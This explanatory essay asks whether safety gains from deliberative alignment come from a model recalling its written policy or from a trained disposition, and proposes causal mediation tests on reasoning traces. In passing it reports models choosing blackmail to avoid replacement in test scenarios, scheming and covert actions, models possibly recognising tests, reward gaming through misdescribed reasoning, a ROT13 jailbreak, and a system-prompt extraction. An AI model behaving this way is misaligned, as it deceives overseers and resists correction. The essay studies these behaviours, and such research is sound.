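# Does explicit policy recall explain the gains from specification-reasoning training?

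## How models are trained to reason over a written policy

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, using numbers called weights to determine which piece comes next. Developers set those weights in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model its knowledge and fluency, and later training shapes how it responds to users. Much of the later training teaches the model when to refuse. For example, it should decline to help a stranger build a weapon but still answer a chemistry student's homework question.

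Developers often write these expectations down in a specification, or policy, which is a document that describes how a model should behave. The model must be trained to learn its content, and two kinds of training are relevant here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects example responses and adjusts the model's weights until it tends to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a grader (usually another model, called a reward model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

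Some models also generate text before the final answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety document that accompanied the model, described how RL had trained it to produce a long trace before responding. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduced these traces to general readers as the model's working, while warning in its title that they are not always reliable.

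Specification-reasoning training teaches a model to refer to a written specification in its reasoning trace and apply it before answering. The best-known version is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024 and used on its o-series reasoning models, including o1. The resulting models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. This may be because they refer to the specification each time, or because the training changed how they tend to behave whether or not they refer to it.

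### The pipeline, step by step

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method briefly, and Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give a longer account in the paper of the same name. The method starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained only to be helpful, with no safety-relevant data. Any caution the model shows in the next step must therefore come from the policy text it is given or from general knowledge it picked up in pretraining.

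OpenAI then takes a large set of safety-related prompts, each with a category label. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) lists illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy among the categories, and each category has its own specification. For each prompt, the pipeline puts the matching specification and an instruction to consult it into the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's message. The model, rather than a human, then writes a trace and an answer. The trace refers to the rules because they are in the model's context.

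A reward model that also has the policy text then discards the poor results. This leaves a set of prompts, each with a trace that discusses the policy and an answer that complies with it.

Next comes the step on which the whole method turns. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left. The model now sees a bare user request and learns to produce a trace that discusses a policy nobody has shown it. The general technique is context distillation: generate responses with a text in the prompt, then train on them with the text removed. In symbols, the examples come from the distribution p(trace, answer | policy, prompt), and training raises p(trace, answer | prompt). The logarithm of that second quantity splits into two parts:

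log p(trace, answer | prompt) = log p(trace | prompt) + log p(answer | prompt, trace)

Raising log p(trace | prompt) teaches the model to bring up the right rule without being asked, and raising log p(answer | prompt, trace) teaches it to give a compliant answer after such a trace. Both change the same weights, so SFT can teach the model to recite rules and make it more cautious in general at the same time.

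Context distillation can also work without recitation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to system prompts for medical and safety tasks. In the safety task, the model judges whether a statement violates safety standards and justifies its judgement. The student model learns from both the teacher's classification and its explanation, but the student no longer sees the instructions and is not required to restate them. In deliberative alignment, by contrast, the training targets themselves refer to the policy.

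The last stage is RL. The model answers safety prompts, and the reward model, which is again given the policy, scores the answers. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, likens this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with an AI in place of the human labellers. According to Guan and colleagues, SFT gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and RL then teaches it to think more effectively.

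The grader has the policy in this stage but does not see the trace. Scott Alexander's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* (2025) explains why with an example from his school days, when a history teacher graded pupils on written reflections about how they had done their homework, and the pupils described diligent research they had never done. Similarly, a grader that scored traces could teach a model to write traces that score well. Hiding the trace does not fully solve the problem. Halstead and Westover argue that the reward model cannot always detect when an answer misdescribes the reasoning behind it, so a model that sometimes lies about its reasoning would earn more reward than one that never lies.

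Because the trace is hidden, RL never directly rewards a model for stating a rule. RL will strengthen the habit indirectly if it leads to better answers, but a habit learned in SFT can also survive when it makes no difference, because RL doesn't penalize it. If a model still cites policy after RL, that is therefore only weak evidence that citing policy improves its answers.

### What recall looks like

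OpenAI's main example is a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training by disguising a request. The user asks for an untraceable payment method for a porn site, so that the police cannot find the owner. The user encodes this request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, and surrounds it with instructions to respond in plain text and not to print the decoded message.

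In its trace, o1 first decodes the cipher letter by letter. It then describes the request as seeking help with illegal or illicit behavior, which it labels "disallowed or borderline disallowed". After writing "Let's check the policy", it reasons that running such a site might be legal but that wanting to hide from the police suggests illegal activity, and it classes the request under the policy as one to facilitate wrongdoing. It then considers the user's formatting instructions, treats the encoding as an attempt to bypass the policy, and decides to refuse. The user sees only one short sentence declining to help.

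This is explicit recall because the trace states a rule, or its content, when the rule is not in the prompt. The example is impressive because the model had to undo a disguise before any rule could apply. But the words "disallowed or borderline disallowed" come before the line about checking the policy, which makes it harder to treat the check as the cause of the refusal. Perhaps recall was already under way, as illicit behavior is itself one of OpenAI's policy categories. Or the model may already have been heading for a refusal, and the check was a learned formality. OpenAI also abridged the trace directly after the line about checking the policy, so the published version contains the category and the verdict but little of the rule's wording.

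Yuan and colleagues published two o3 traces for prompts that ask for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One prompt reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answers it in full. The published part of that trace doesn't mention policy. The other prompt opens by asking how to light the charge. Its trace includes a rule, in quotation marks, about instructions that facilitate the making or use of weapons, and o3 refuses.

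So recall and refusal are either both present or both absent. We would expect this if recalling the rule caused the refusal, but also if the blunter wording of the second prompt separately caused the policy talk in the trace and the refusal in the answer.

### The designers' claim

OpenAI claims that the trained model can "retrieve relevant policies at inference time", meaning when it answers a user, and apply them to the case. The model has to do more here than during data generation, when the pipeline looked up the category and supplied the right specification. Without that lookup, the model must work out which rules are relevant and produce them from its weights. Guan and colleagues describe the result as models that are "right for the right reasons".

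OpenAI contrasts this approach with two older methods. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses and training favours the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model does much of the judging, using a list of written principles. A specification may guide the judges in either method, but OpenAI objects that it is used only to produce training labels, so the model being trained has to infer the standard from which responses are labelled good. OpenAI argues that this process loses knowledge of the specification, resulting in poor data efficiency and badly placed boundaries between what the model allows and what it refuses. OpenAI also contrasts its approach with Self-REFINE, in which a model revises its answers at inference time along a fixed path, without having learned a specification to revise them against.

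OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that it combined with jailbreaks, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse. The o1 models resisted more of the jailbreaks and refused fewer of the harmless prompts. Both results matter because a model can do well on either test alone by refusing everything or nothing. OpenAI also reports that the training generalises well to safety scenarios unlike those in the training data.

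These comparisons are weak evidence about recall, though, because the models differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training. Even if the models were otherwise matched, comparing deliberative alignment with constitutional AI would change two things at once. The deliberative alignment model would have learned the text of the policy and would also have time to reason before answering, so a gain could come from either.

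Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, based his defence mainly on the reasoning. He called constitutional AI great work but said the difference was basically one of "system 1" against "system 2", the psychologists' terms for fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate thought. Constitutional AI trains a model on a prompt with a good response and a bad one. Even if a constitution guided the choice between them, the model never learns the constitution's text or how to reason about it in a particular case. Barak considers that ability crucial to performance in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a model whose safety training was in English gets a request in another language or in code.

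Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that Guan and colleagues do not check whether hiding the reasoning helps. Barak's distinction is a plausible account of how the method might work, but it does not replace that check, because a model can produce slow, deliberate text even when a fast, trained reaction determines its decision.

### Two explanations for the same gains

According to the recall explanation, training stores the policy in the model's weights, the model writes out the relevant rule when a request calls for it, and the written rule then shapes the answer. If so, preventing the recall should remove most of the gain, and corrupting the recalled rule should also corrupt the answer.

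The disposition explanation is that the same training changes what the model tends to do, whether or not it states a rule first. Fine-tuning on examples of careful reasoning followed by compliant answers could teach it to recognise dangerous requests and refuse them, and RL, which scores only the answers, could reinforce that tendency directly. Policy citations would be a by-product of the training data, so stopping the model from recalling the policy should leave most of the gain intact.

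Explicit policy recall could well explain only part of the gains, and how much it explains could differ between an obvious request for a bomb recipe and a borderline question about medication. Alexander doubts that a model's trace is quite its true reasoning, but he calls traces in general "load-bearing" because current models think less well without them. He may be right, but that wouldn't settle whether recalling the policy helps. A trace could help a model decode a cipher or notice a user's intent even if the sentence that cites the policy adds nothing.

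If the gains come from recalling the policy, a developer can read traces to find out which rule a model misapplied, and can expect a rewritten rule to change the decisions that depend on it. If the gains come from a disposition instead, the trace may cite the right clause while the decision depends on something else, and an auditor who reads only the trace will miss this.

### Later models

For GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI kept the same SFT stage, which removes the policy from the prompt, and mainly changed the RL reward. Yuan and colleagues call this safe-completion training. One reward model scores the final response's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward, however useful it might be. To illustrate with made-up scores, a curt refusal that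 scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness would get a reward of 0.1, while a safe general overview might get 0.6. As before, the reward doesn't depend on the trace.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, where the user's purpose could be innocent or harmful. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale. The comparison can't show what recall contributed, because the training changed both the reward and the response options the model learned in SFT. OpenAI's revised policy disallows "highly actionable" support for wrongdoing, and GPT-5's published trace for the engineering version of the pyrotechnics request includes that phrase in quotation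 marks. This suggests that wording from the policy reaches the weights, but it is harder to establish whether that wording determines the answer.

OpenAI has also applied the method beyond refusals, training versions of o3 and o4-mini on a specification against scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which could account for part of the drop. In 2026 Anthropic used a copy of the SFT stage as a baseline for a training method of its own, on open Qwen models.

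Outside researchers cannot rerun or alter OpenAI's training of o1 or o3, but they can experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a deliberatively aligned OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes it as trained in the same two stages: SFT to recall and reason over safety specifications, then RL with a safety-aware judge. Researchers can cut one of its reasoning traces short or rewrite the rule in it, then see whether the answer changes.

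## How to separate the effect of recall from the effect of training

Training changes a model's weights. When a request arrives, the weights produce a trace, and then the weights and the trace together produce the answer. Training can therefore change the answer by two routes:

- weights → trace → answer
- weights → answer

The mediated effect is the part of the gain that training produces by changing the trace, and the direct effect is the part that would remain if the trace stayed as it was before training.

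The same problem arises in medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. To measure the drug's direct effect, a doctor would have to give patients the drug but keep each patient's aspirin dose at what they would have taken without the drug. To measure the effect mediated by aspirin, the doctor would have to withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug.

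Both comparisons require the same patient with and without treatment, which Pearl points out is rarely feasible. They are much easier with language models, because a researcher who has the weights from before and after training can run both versions on the same request, save the two traces and paste either trace into either model.

### The four combinations

Let Y(w, t) be the violation rate: the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies when it has weights w and trace t. Both w and t can be old (from before training) or new (from after it). Y(old, old) and Y(new, new) describe the two models as they normally run. For Y(new, old), the researcher puts the original model's trace where the trained model would write its own, marks the reasoning as finished and has the trained model write only the answer. Y(old, new) is the reverse. The gains are then:

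- Total gain = Y(old, old) − Y(new, new)
- Direct effect = Y(old, old) − Y(new, old)
- Mediated effect, changing the trace first = Y(old, old) − Y(old, new)
- Mediated effect, changing the weights first = Y(new, old) − Y(new, new)

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied Pearl's definitions to reasoning chains, but the cause it studied was a change to the problem in the prompt, whereas the cause here is a change in the weights.

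The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Old trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 40% | 18% |
| **New weights** | 12% | 5% |

Training cuts violations by 35 points, from 40% to 5%. Suppose a researcher changes the weights first and keeps the old trace. Violations fall to 12%, so the new weights account for 28 points and the new trace for the other 7. If the researcher changes the trace first, violations fall to 18%, so the new trace accounts for 22 points and the new weights for the other 13.

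Both calculations are correct and both add up to 35 points, but reasoning accounts for 7 points (20%) of the gain in one and 22 points (63%) in the other. In the terms of *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the 7 points are the "total" indirect effect and the 22 points are the "pure" indirect effect.

The 15-point gap between them is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the trace depends on which weights receive it. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it that uses all four combinations, which here is 5 − 18 − 12 + 40 = 15. In the simplest case that fits the table, neither change ever undoes the other's improvement, and training fixes 35 of 100 harmful requests. Of those 35, 13 need the new weights, 7 need the new trace, and 15 would be fixed by either change alone, so it isn't meaningful to ask what share of those 15 belongs to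 reasoning.

An interaction can also make the direct and indirect effects both zero even though the treatment works. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it, where neither works alone. Specification-reasoning training could behave like this if it taught a model both to state rules and to obey the rules it states. The original model would ignore a pasted rule and the trained model would misbehave without one, so only the trained model with a rule would be safe.

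*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) distinguishes this kind of case from pure mediation, where the intermediate step works without the original cause. For example, radiation damage to the gonads can cause infertility after the exposure ends. In the paper's simplified account, damage from acid reflux heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. Similarly, Y(old, new) shows whether a trained model's trace can improve a model without that training.

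Pearl proved that the direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect in linear systems. They need not do so in nonlinear systems, and there is little reason to expect a language model to be linear, so a single "share due to reasoning" may not exist. Reporting all four rates is more informative than choosing an order and publishing one percentage.

### From an effect of the trace to an effect of recall

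If the mediated effect is large in both orders, we can conclude that the trace matters, but not that stating rules matters, because a trace contains much more than stated rules.

A trace may help by making the model more cautious in general. *SAFEPATH* (2025) describes a model that begins its reasoning on harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and repeats the phrase when its reasoning starts to drift towards unsafe content. The phrase contains no rule, but it steers what follows. A trace may also help the model work out what the user wants, as when o1 decoded the ROT13 request.

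Measuring recall therefore requires a narrower edit, which removes the sentences that state the rule and keeps the decoding, the analysis of intent and everything else:

Effect of explicit recall = Y(new, trace without the rule) − Y(new, new)

Removing a rule from a trace is difficult because the model may state it again as it continues reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by repeatedly regenerating the rest of the trace until the deleted content no longer reappears. The paper applies the method to test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to avoid being replaced. The models' sentences about their own survival were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. A reason stated in a trace can therefore sound like the motive but have little effect on the model's choice.

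Conversely, information can affect an answer through a trace that never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They then gave the model the unhinted question along with traces that did not mention the hint. The traces still raised the probability of the hinted answer. In a similar experiment on 40 questions, Macar and colleagues found that the bias usually built up gradually over the trace. The hinted models also wrote "Wait", a common sign of backtracking, 30% less often.

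A policy in the weights could work in the same way. A model that has learned a rule about drug doses might check in its trace how much the user wants to take and decide accordingly, without ever mentioning the rule. This is knowledge of the rule without explicit recall. It is still a disposition, because the behaviour does not depend on stating the rule first, but it is far more specific than a general reluctance to discuss drugs. Quizzing the model will not settle which it has, because a model may be able to recite a rule that it doesn't use. A more useful test is to give the model cases where the policy's line is in an unexpected place. Its answers should follow that line if it has learned the rule, whether or not the trace states it, and should depend on how dangerous the request sounds if it is only generally cautious.

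*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separately requires that the steps in a trace affect the answer and that the trace disclose all the critical causes. A trace shaped by an unstated rule can meet the first requirement but fail the second.

### Tests and what each explanation predicts

Researchers can intervene at several points in the chain. The predictions below assume that only one explanation is correct, so if both are partly correct, the results should fall in between.

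| Test | If the gain comes from explicit recall | If the gain comes from a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Turn reasoning off | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Transplant the trace | The original model improves sharply with the trained model's trace, and the trained model gets worse with the original's | Each model behaves much as it did with its own trace |
| Restore the policy to the prompt | The original model nearly catches up, and the trained model improves mainly where it had misremembered a rule | The original model still lags, and the trained model changes little |
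| Swap a clause in the trace for a different one | The answer follows the new clause | The answer stays the same |
| Remove reasoning from the training data | The resulting model gains much less | The resulting model gains about as much |

Turning off a finished model's reasoning shows whether its trace helps it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, generated 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without, used four classifiers to label them as refusals or not, and checked whether the majority verdict changed. This test does not show how much of the gain from training passes through the trace. To measure that, the researcher must also turn off the original model's reasoning and calculate Y(old, none) − Y(new, none), the gain that remains when neither model can reason.

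Even that figure is not the direct effect defined earlier, because it uses an empty trace instead of the old one. Pearl uses the term "controlled effect" when the experimenter chooses the level at which to fix the mediator, which here is the trace. This effect can differ greatly from the natural one. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment does nothing if the doctor keeps aspirin at its untreated level of zero (the natural effect), but it works if the doctor fixes aspirin at a normal dose (a controlled effect).

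In a transplant, the receiving model still has a trace, but that trace may reveal the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave models growing portions of another model's reasoning on competition mathematics. When the receiving models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the trace had stated the solution. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. A safety trace often ends with a decision to refuse, as o1's did, so an original model that receives it may copy the verdict without applying the rule. The researcher can cut the trace before the verdict, but if the receiving model then continues the reasoning, it generates part of the trace itself.

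If the trained model doesn't improve when the policy is restored to its prompt, it may already recall the policy perfectly, or it may not use the text. The original model's result is more informative because that model hasn't learned the policy or the habits that came with it.

Swapping a clause is the most direct test of whether a stated rule matters. Barez and colleagues suggest that, in reasoning generally, an assertion is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. But if the answer follows the swapped clause, that shows only that the model can obey a rule in its trace. The rule it normally writes might just match what it would have done anyway.

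Removing reasoning from the training data tests a different claim from the other four, since it produces a new model with different weights. If that model behaves as well as the usual one, the gain did not require training on examples of recall. The usual model might still rely on recall, because the two models could have learned to reach the same decisions in different ways.

### Confounds

A model that has always reasoned before answering may commit more violations when it can't reason simply because the format is unfamiliar, which would look like evidence for recall. Edits to a trace tend to have the opposite problem and understate the effect of recall. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences they had written or taken from other traces, and the effects clustered around zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point in its own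 reasoning had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. A handwritten clause may therefore fail to change an answer because the model disregards it. One safeguard is to make a similar edit unrelated to policy and measure how much that alone changes the model's behavior.

Training data can create a similar problem. In one experiment, *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the reasoning from refusals but kept it in answers to harmless requests. The paper suggests that having to switch between thinking and not thinking may have destabilised the model's reasoning. The model might also have learned to treat a missing reasoning trace as a cue to refuse.

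The violation rate Y, usually called the attack success rate (ASR), can also fall because a model refuses everything, so researchers need to measure the over-refusal rate (ORR) too, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. When Ri and colleagues applied ThinkSafe's training to Qwen3-8B, an open model, its ASR fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but its ORR rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. The fall in ASR alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned to recognise harm. Researchers should repeat most of the calculations above with ORR in place of Y, because a trace that applies rules accurately ought to lower the ASR without raising the ORR much, whereas general caution would lower the ASR and raise the ORR.

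Differences are hard to measure on a benchmark when scores are near the ceiling. If a trained model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, the trace can add at most one point, however much it helps on harder requests. Ri and colleagues found standard safety benchmarks nearly saturated, so they used harder ones, with 2,500 harmful prompts in all. The limit also distorts the split between direct and mediated effects. In the invented example, the new weights alone remove 28 points of violations and the new trace alone removes 22. These add up to 50 points, but the original model's violation rate was only 40%. Because the rate cannot fall below zero, this limit accounts for at least 10 points of the 15-point interaction.

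The choice of which traces to test matters as well. Suppose a researcher swaps clauses only in traces that led to a correct answer. Let C be 1 when the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 when the answer changes appropriately after the edit. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how far the score on correct answers departs from the score on all traces:

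Gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive if correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to respond properly to the edit. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, this gap was 7.4 percentage points for the model GLM-5.3. Differences in the number of operations that the researchers could edit accounted for 42.8% of it.

With safety policies, the gap could have the opposite sign. The requests a model handles correctly may include many blatant ones that it would refuse whatever clause appeared in its trace. Testing only the correctly handled requests would then make recall look less important than it is. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace for which the appropriate response to the edit is known, which avoids bias in either direction.

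## How well a trained model recalls a long policy

Explicit recall can explain a model's good behavior only when the model recalls the policy, so it matters how often and how accurately it does so. If a model mentions its policy in 60% of the cases where the policy is relevant, explicit recall can't explain its good behavior in the other 40%. "Recall" can mean reciting a rule when asked, bringing up the relevant rule when a request calls for it, or applying the rule correctly to the case.

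A model that can recite a rule word for word on request could still fail to recall it unprompted. A question about a rule indicates what to look for, whereas a user asking about a chemical reaction won't mention the clause on weapons. Even if the model recalls that clause, it could misjudge whether the clause covers the request. A model could also apply a rule that it can't recite, much as native English speakers put adjectives in the right order without being able to state the rule. *PolicyLLM* (2026), a benchmark on public policy, similarly separates memorising a document from understanding and applying it. But its questions come with a policy attached, so they don't test whether a model recalls a rule unprompted.

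### Reciting the policy on request

The best-known case of recitation involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that a user named Richard Weiss was extracting the model's system prompt on the day of its release when the output included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss regenerated the response ten times and got the same text each time, apart from one dropped parenthetical. This makes it less likely that the model had made the section up, as models often do with parts of their system prompts. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss then had several copies of the model reconstruct the full text together.

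The result was a document of about 14,000 tokens covering Anthropic's mission, how Claude should rank its priorities, and a few things Claude must never do. Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said the extractions weren't always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

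Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times that of the extracted text. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the difference in length doesn't mean that Claude had recalled only 40% of it. Neither Willison nor The Decoder measured how much of the wording overlaps. Askell's remark is therefore the best evidence of accuracy, since she could compare the extractions with the original. The ten matching responses show only that the output was stable, which doesn't establish that it was accurate.

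The extraction shows that weights can store long passages of a specification in close to the original wording, but not that Claude uses those passages in ordinary conversations, where nobody is trying to extract the text. Anthropic has also run recall evaluations on models it trained on documents about their principles, but a good score on such a test wouldn't show that a model uses what it can recall either.

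In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for content moderation on roughly a hundred policies of the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. They first used continued pretraining, which means training a model on new text in the same way as in pretraining. When they asked the resulting model to classify accounts, it began its answers with things like the policy code "P-0" and never with a classification. It had stored something about the policies but couldn't use it for the task. SFT on about 41,000 labelled accounts then taught it to give verdicts.

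The stored policies helped once the model could use them. After continued pretraining on the policies and SFT, the model caught 71.3% of risky accounts at a threshold where at least 95% of the accounts it flagged were risky. A model with the same SFT but no continued pretraining caught 56.2%. Continued pretraining on fraud-related and general text without the policies gave 55.7%, so the policy content seems to have made the difference. The final model outputs only a verdict, with no reasoning trace, so this gain can't have come from explicit recall. The gain was also narrow, since overall accuracy was 83.5% with continued pretraining and 84.0% without it. Both models also had the policy in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy stored in the weights can replace one in the prompt.

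### Bringing up the right clause

In an online discussion of deliberative alignment, the practitioner williawa gave rough figures from their own informal experiments. When a model generated traces with the specification in its prompt, 80 to 90% of the unfiltered traces mentioned relevant parts of it. A model trained on those traces then mentioned the specification unprompted in 80 to 90% of the cases where it was relevant.

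We would expect that match if SFT teaches a model to imitate how often the examples cite the policy. The habit carried over less well to a new format. A model that williawa trained only on single-turn conversations mentioned the specification in perhaps 50% of the relevant multi-turn ones. The figure was 90% when williawa filtered the traces before training, as OpenAI does. These figures are one person's recollections, with no details about the models, the number of conversations or how williawa judged relevance.

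If the figures are roughly right, two models that differ mainly in filtering cite the policy at very different rates in multi-turn chats. Comparing how they behave in those chats would be an easy way to test whether recall drives good behavior. If it does, the model that cites the policy less should also break more rules, mostly in the chats where it doesn't mention the policy. williawa doesn't report how the models behaved.

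Filtering may matter less for other purposes. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) left it out of their version of deliberative alignment in *SIGMA* because all the responses they sampled in a pilot already complied with the specification. But that pilot checked for compliance, and a response can comply even if its reasoning trace doesn't mention the right clause.

In SIGMA, a model generates its own training tasks from a specification, here one adapted largely from Claude's constitution. Researchers from Apple and Johns Hopkins University trained one copy of Qwen 3.6-27B with SFT on traces written under an instruction to cite the relevant clauses and quote them where necessary, and another with RL that graded only the final response. They then compared the two copies' traces from a scenario in which the model organises a climate conference and a user asks how to handle sceptics in subtle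 ways that humans might not notice.

With no specification in the prompt, the SFT copy reproduced clause identifiers and text verbatim, even in its answer to the user. The RL copy reached the same conclusion without referring to the specification. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL internalises the behavior rather than the habit of citing. However, both copies started from the original Qwen model, so the RL copy had never learned to cite. The comparison therefore doesn't show what RL does to a model that already cites its policy, as in OpenAI's pipeline. The original model also gave a safe response in this scenario, so a safe response didn't require the citations.

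The RL copy improved a great deal on other tests. In one, an email agent learns that its company is about to replace it. The rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% in the original model to 9.0% in the RL copy and 3.8% in the SFT copy, so most of that gain did not require training on examples that cite the policy. To say more, we'd need to know how often the RL copy refers to the specification in its traces across the whole test, and the paper gives only one example.

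Most of the available figures for deployed models concern what users see. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons a range of models gave for not complying with requests. Ethical reasons made up 70%, refusals without a reason 23%, appeals to policy 6% and lack of ability 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time. A model can discuss policy in its trace and leave it out of its answer, as o1 did with the ROT13 request, so the 6% is not a recall rate. A model that gives ethical reasons may also be recalling its specification, since a specification can consist largely of ethical principles.

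A model may also cite a policy that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight models that classify content under a policy in the prompt. OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that reflects neither OpenAI's policies nor the one supplied, but it doesn't say how often this happens. To measure how often a deployed model cites the right clause, a researcher would have to compare each clause it cites with the one that governs the request. None of these works does that, so we don't know how much of the good behavior of o1 or its successors could be due to explicit recall.

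### Applying nested rules

Business policies are easier to study than safety policies because their rules usually have one correct result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, discuss an airline policy that sets the number of free checked bags per passenger:

| | Basic economy | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular member** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
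| **Silver member** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Gold member** | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each extra bag costs $50. The policy states this in prose as a nested condition: if the customer is a silver member, then if the cabin is economy, each passenger gets two free bags. The fee is then:

Fee = $50 × max(0, bags − passengers × allowance)

A silver member who flies alone in economy with two bags should therefore pay nothing. A model that has to recall this policy could make several mistakes. If it recalls the row for regular members, it will allow one free bag and charge $50 for the other. If it recalls only that extra bags cost $50, it will charge the same amount without checking the allowance. It might also have learned the general pattern, that each higher tier gets one more bag, but not the exception. It would then handle the silver member correctly but give a gold member in business class four free bags instead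 of three, so the gold member is the more informative test case.

Claude Sonnet 4 made this kind of error on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The customer was a silver member in economy who had one checked bag and wanted to add another. The model had looked up her membership and had the full policy in its prompt, yet it tried to charge her $50 for the second bag. It didn't need to recall anything from its weights, so the error was in applying the policy. But a model that recalled the wrong row would have charged her the same amount, so we often can't tell from a wrong answer alone which ability failed.

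Liu and colleagues built a benchmark generator called CC-Gen to study such failures systematically. It produces a policy document, databases, tools for searching them, user requests and the correct sequence of actions for each request. A researcher can adjust its difficulty along four dimensions:

- environment: the number of databases
- task: the number of task types and of values the model must calculate for each
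- workflow: how deeply the policy's if-else conditions nest
- query: any special demands in the user's request

The rules are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on common sense. One value might be the larger of a database entry and 48. In pilot tests on Qwen3-8B, nesting affected success much more than the number of databases, which made little difference, with success rates of 91%, 87% and 88% for three, five and ten databases.

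In the main experiment, the researchers replaced the policy in the prompt with a short identifier, similar to a file number. This shortens the input by up to 97.3%, which saves a great deal of computation. It also makes recall easier than in deliberative alignment, because the identifier specifies which policy applies. They then used SFT on 1,000 to 30,000 worked trajectories, each containing a request, step-by-step reasoning, and the correct tool calls with their results. The table gives success rates for policies with five task types and five values per task. Both trained versions were trained on 30,000 trajectories.

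| | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B, untrained, policy in prompt** | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B, SFT** | 98% | 59% | 52% |
| **Qwen2.5-32B, continued pretraining and SFT** | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| **Qwen3-32B, untrained, policy in prompt** | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| **Qwen3-32B, SFT** | 78% | 42% | 36% |
| **Qwen3-32B, continued pretraining and SFT** | 80% | 57% | 47% |

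With SFT alone, Qwen2.5-32B's success rate falls from 98% with one level of nesting to 52% with three. With only 10,000 trajectories, it falls from 95% to 26%. A task fails if any of its five values is wrong. If errors in the values were independent, a 98% success rate would correspond to getting each value right 99.6% of the time, and 52% to about 88%. Fairly small drops in accuracy on each value can therefore cause a large drop in task success.

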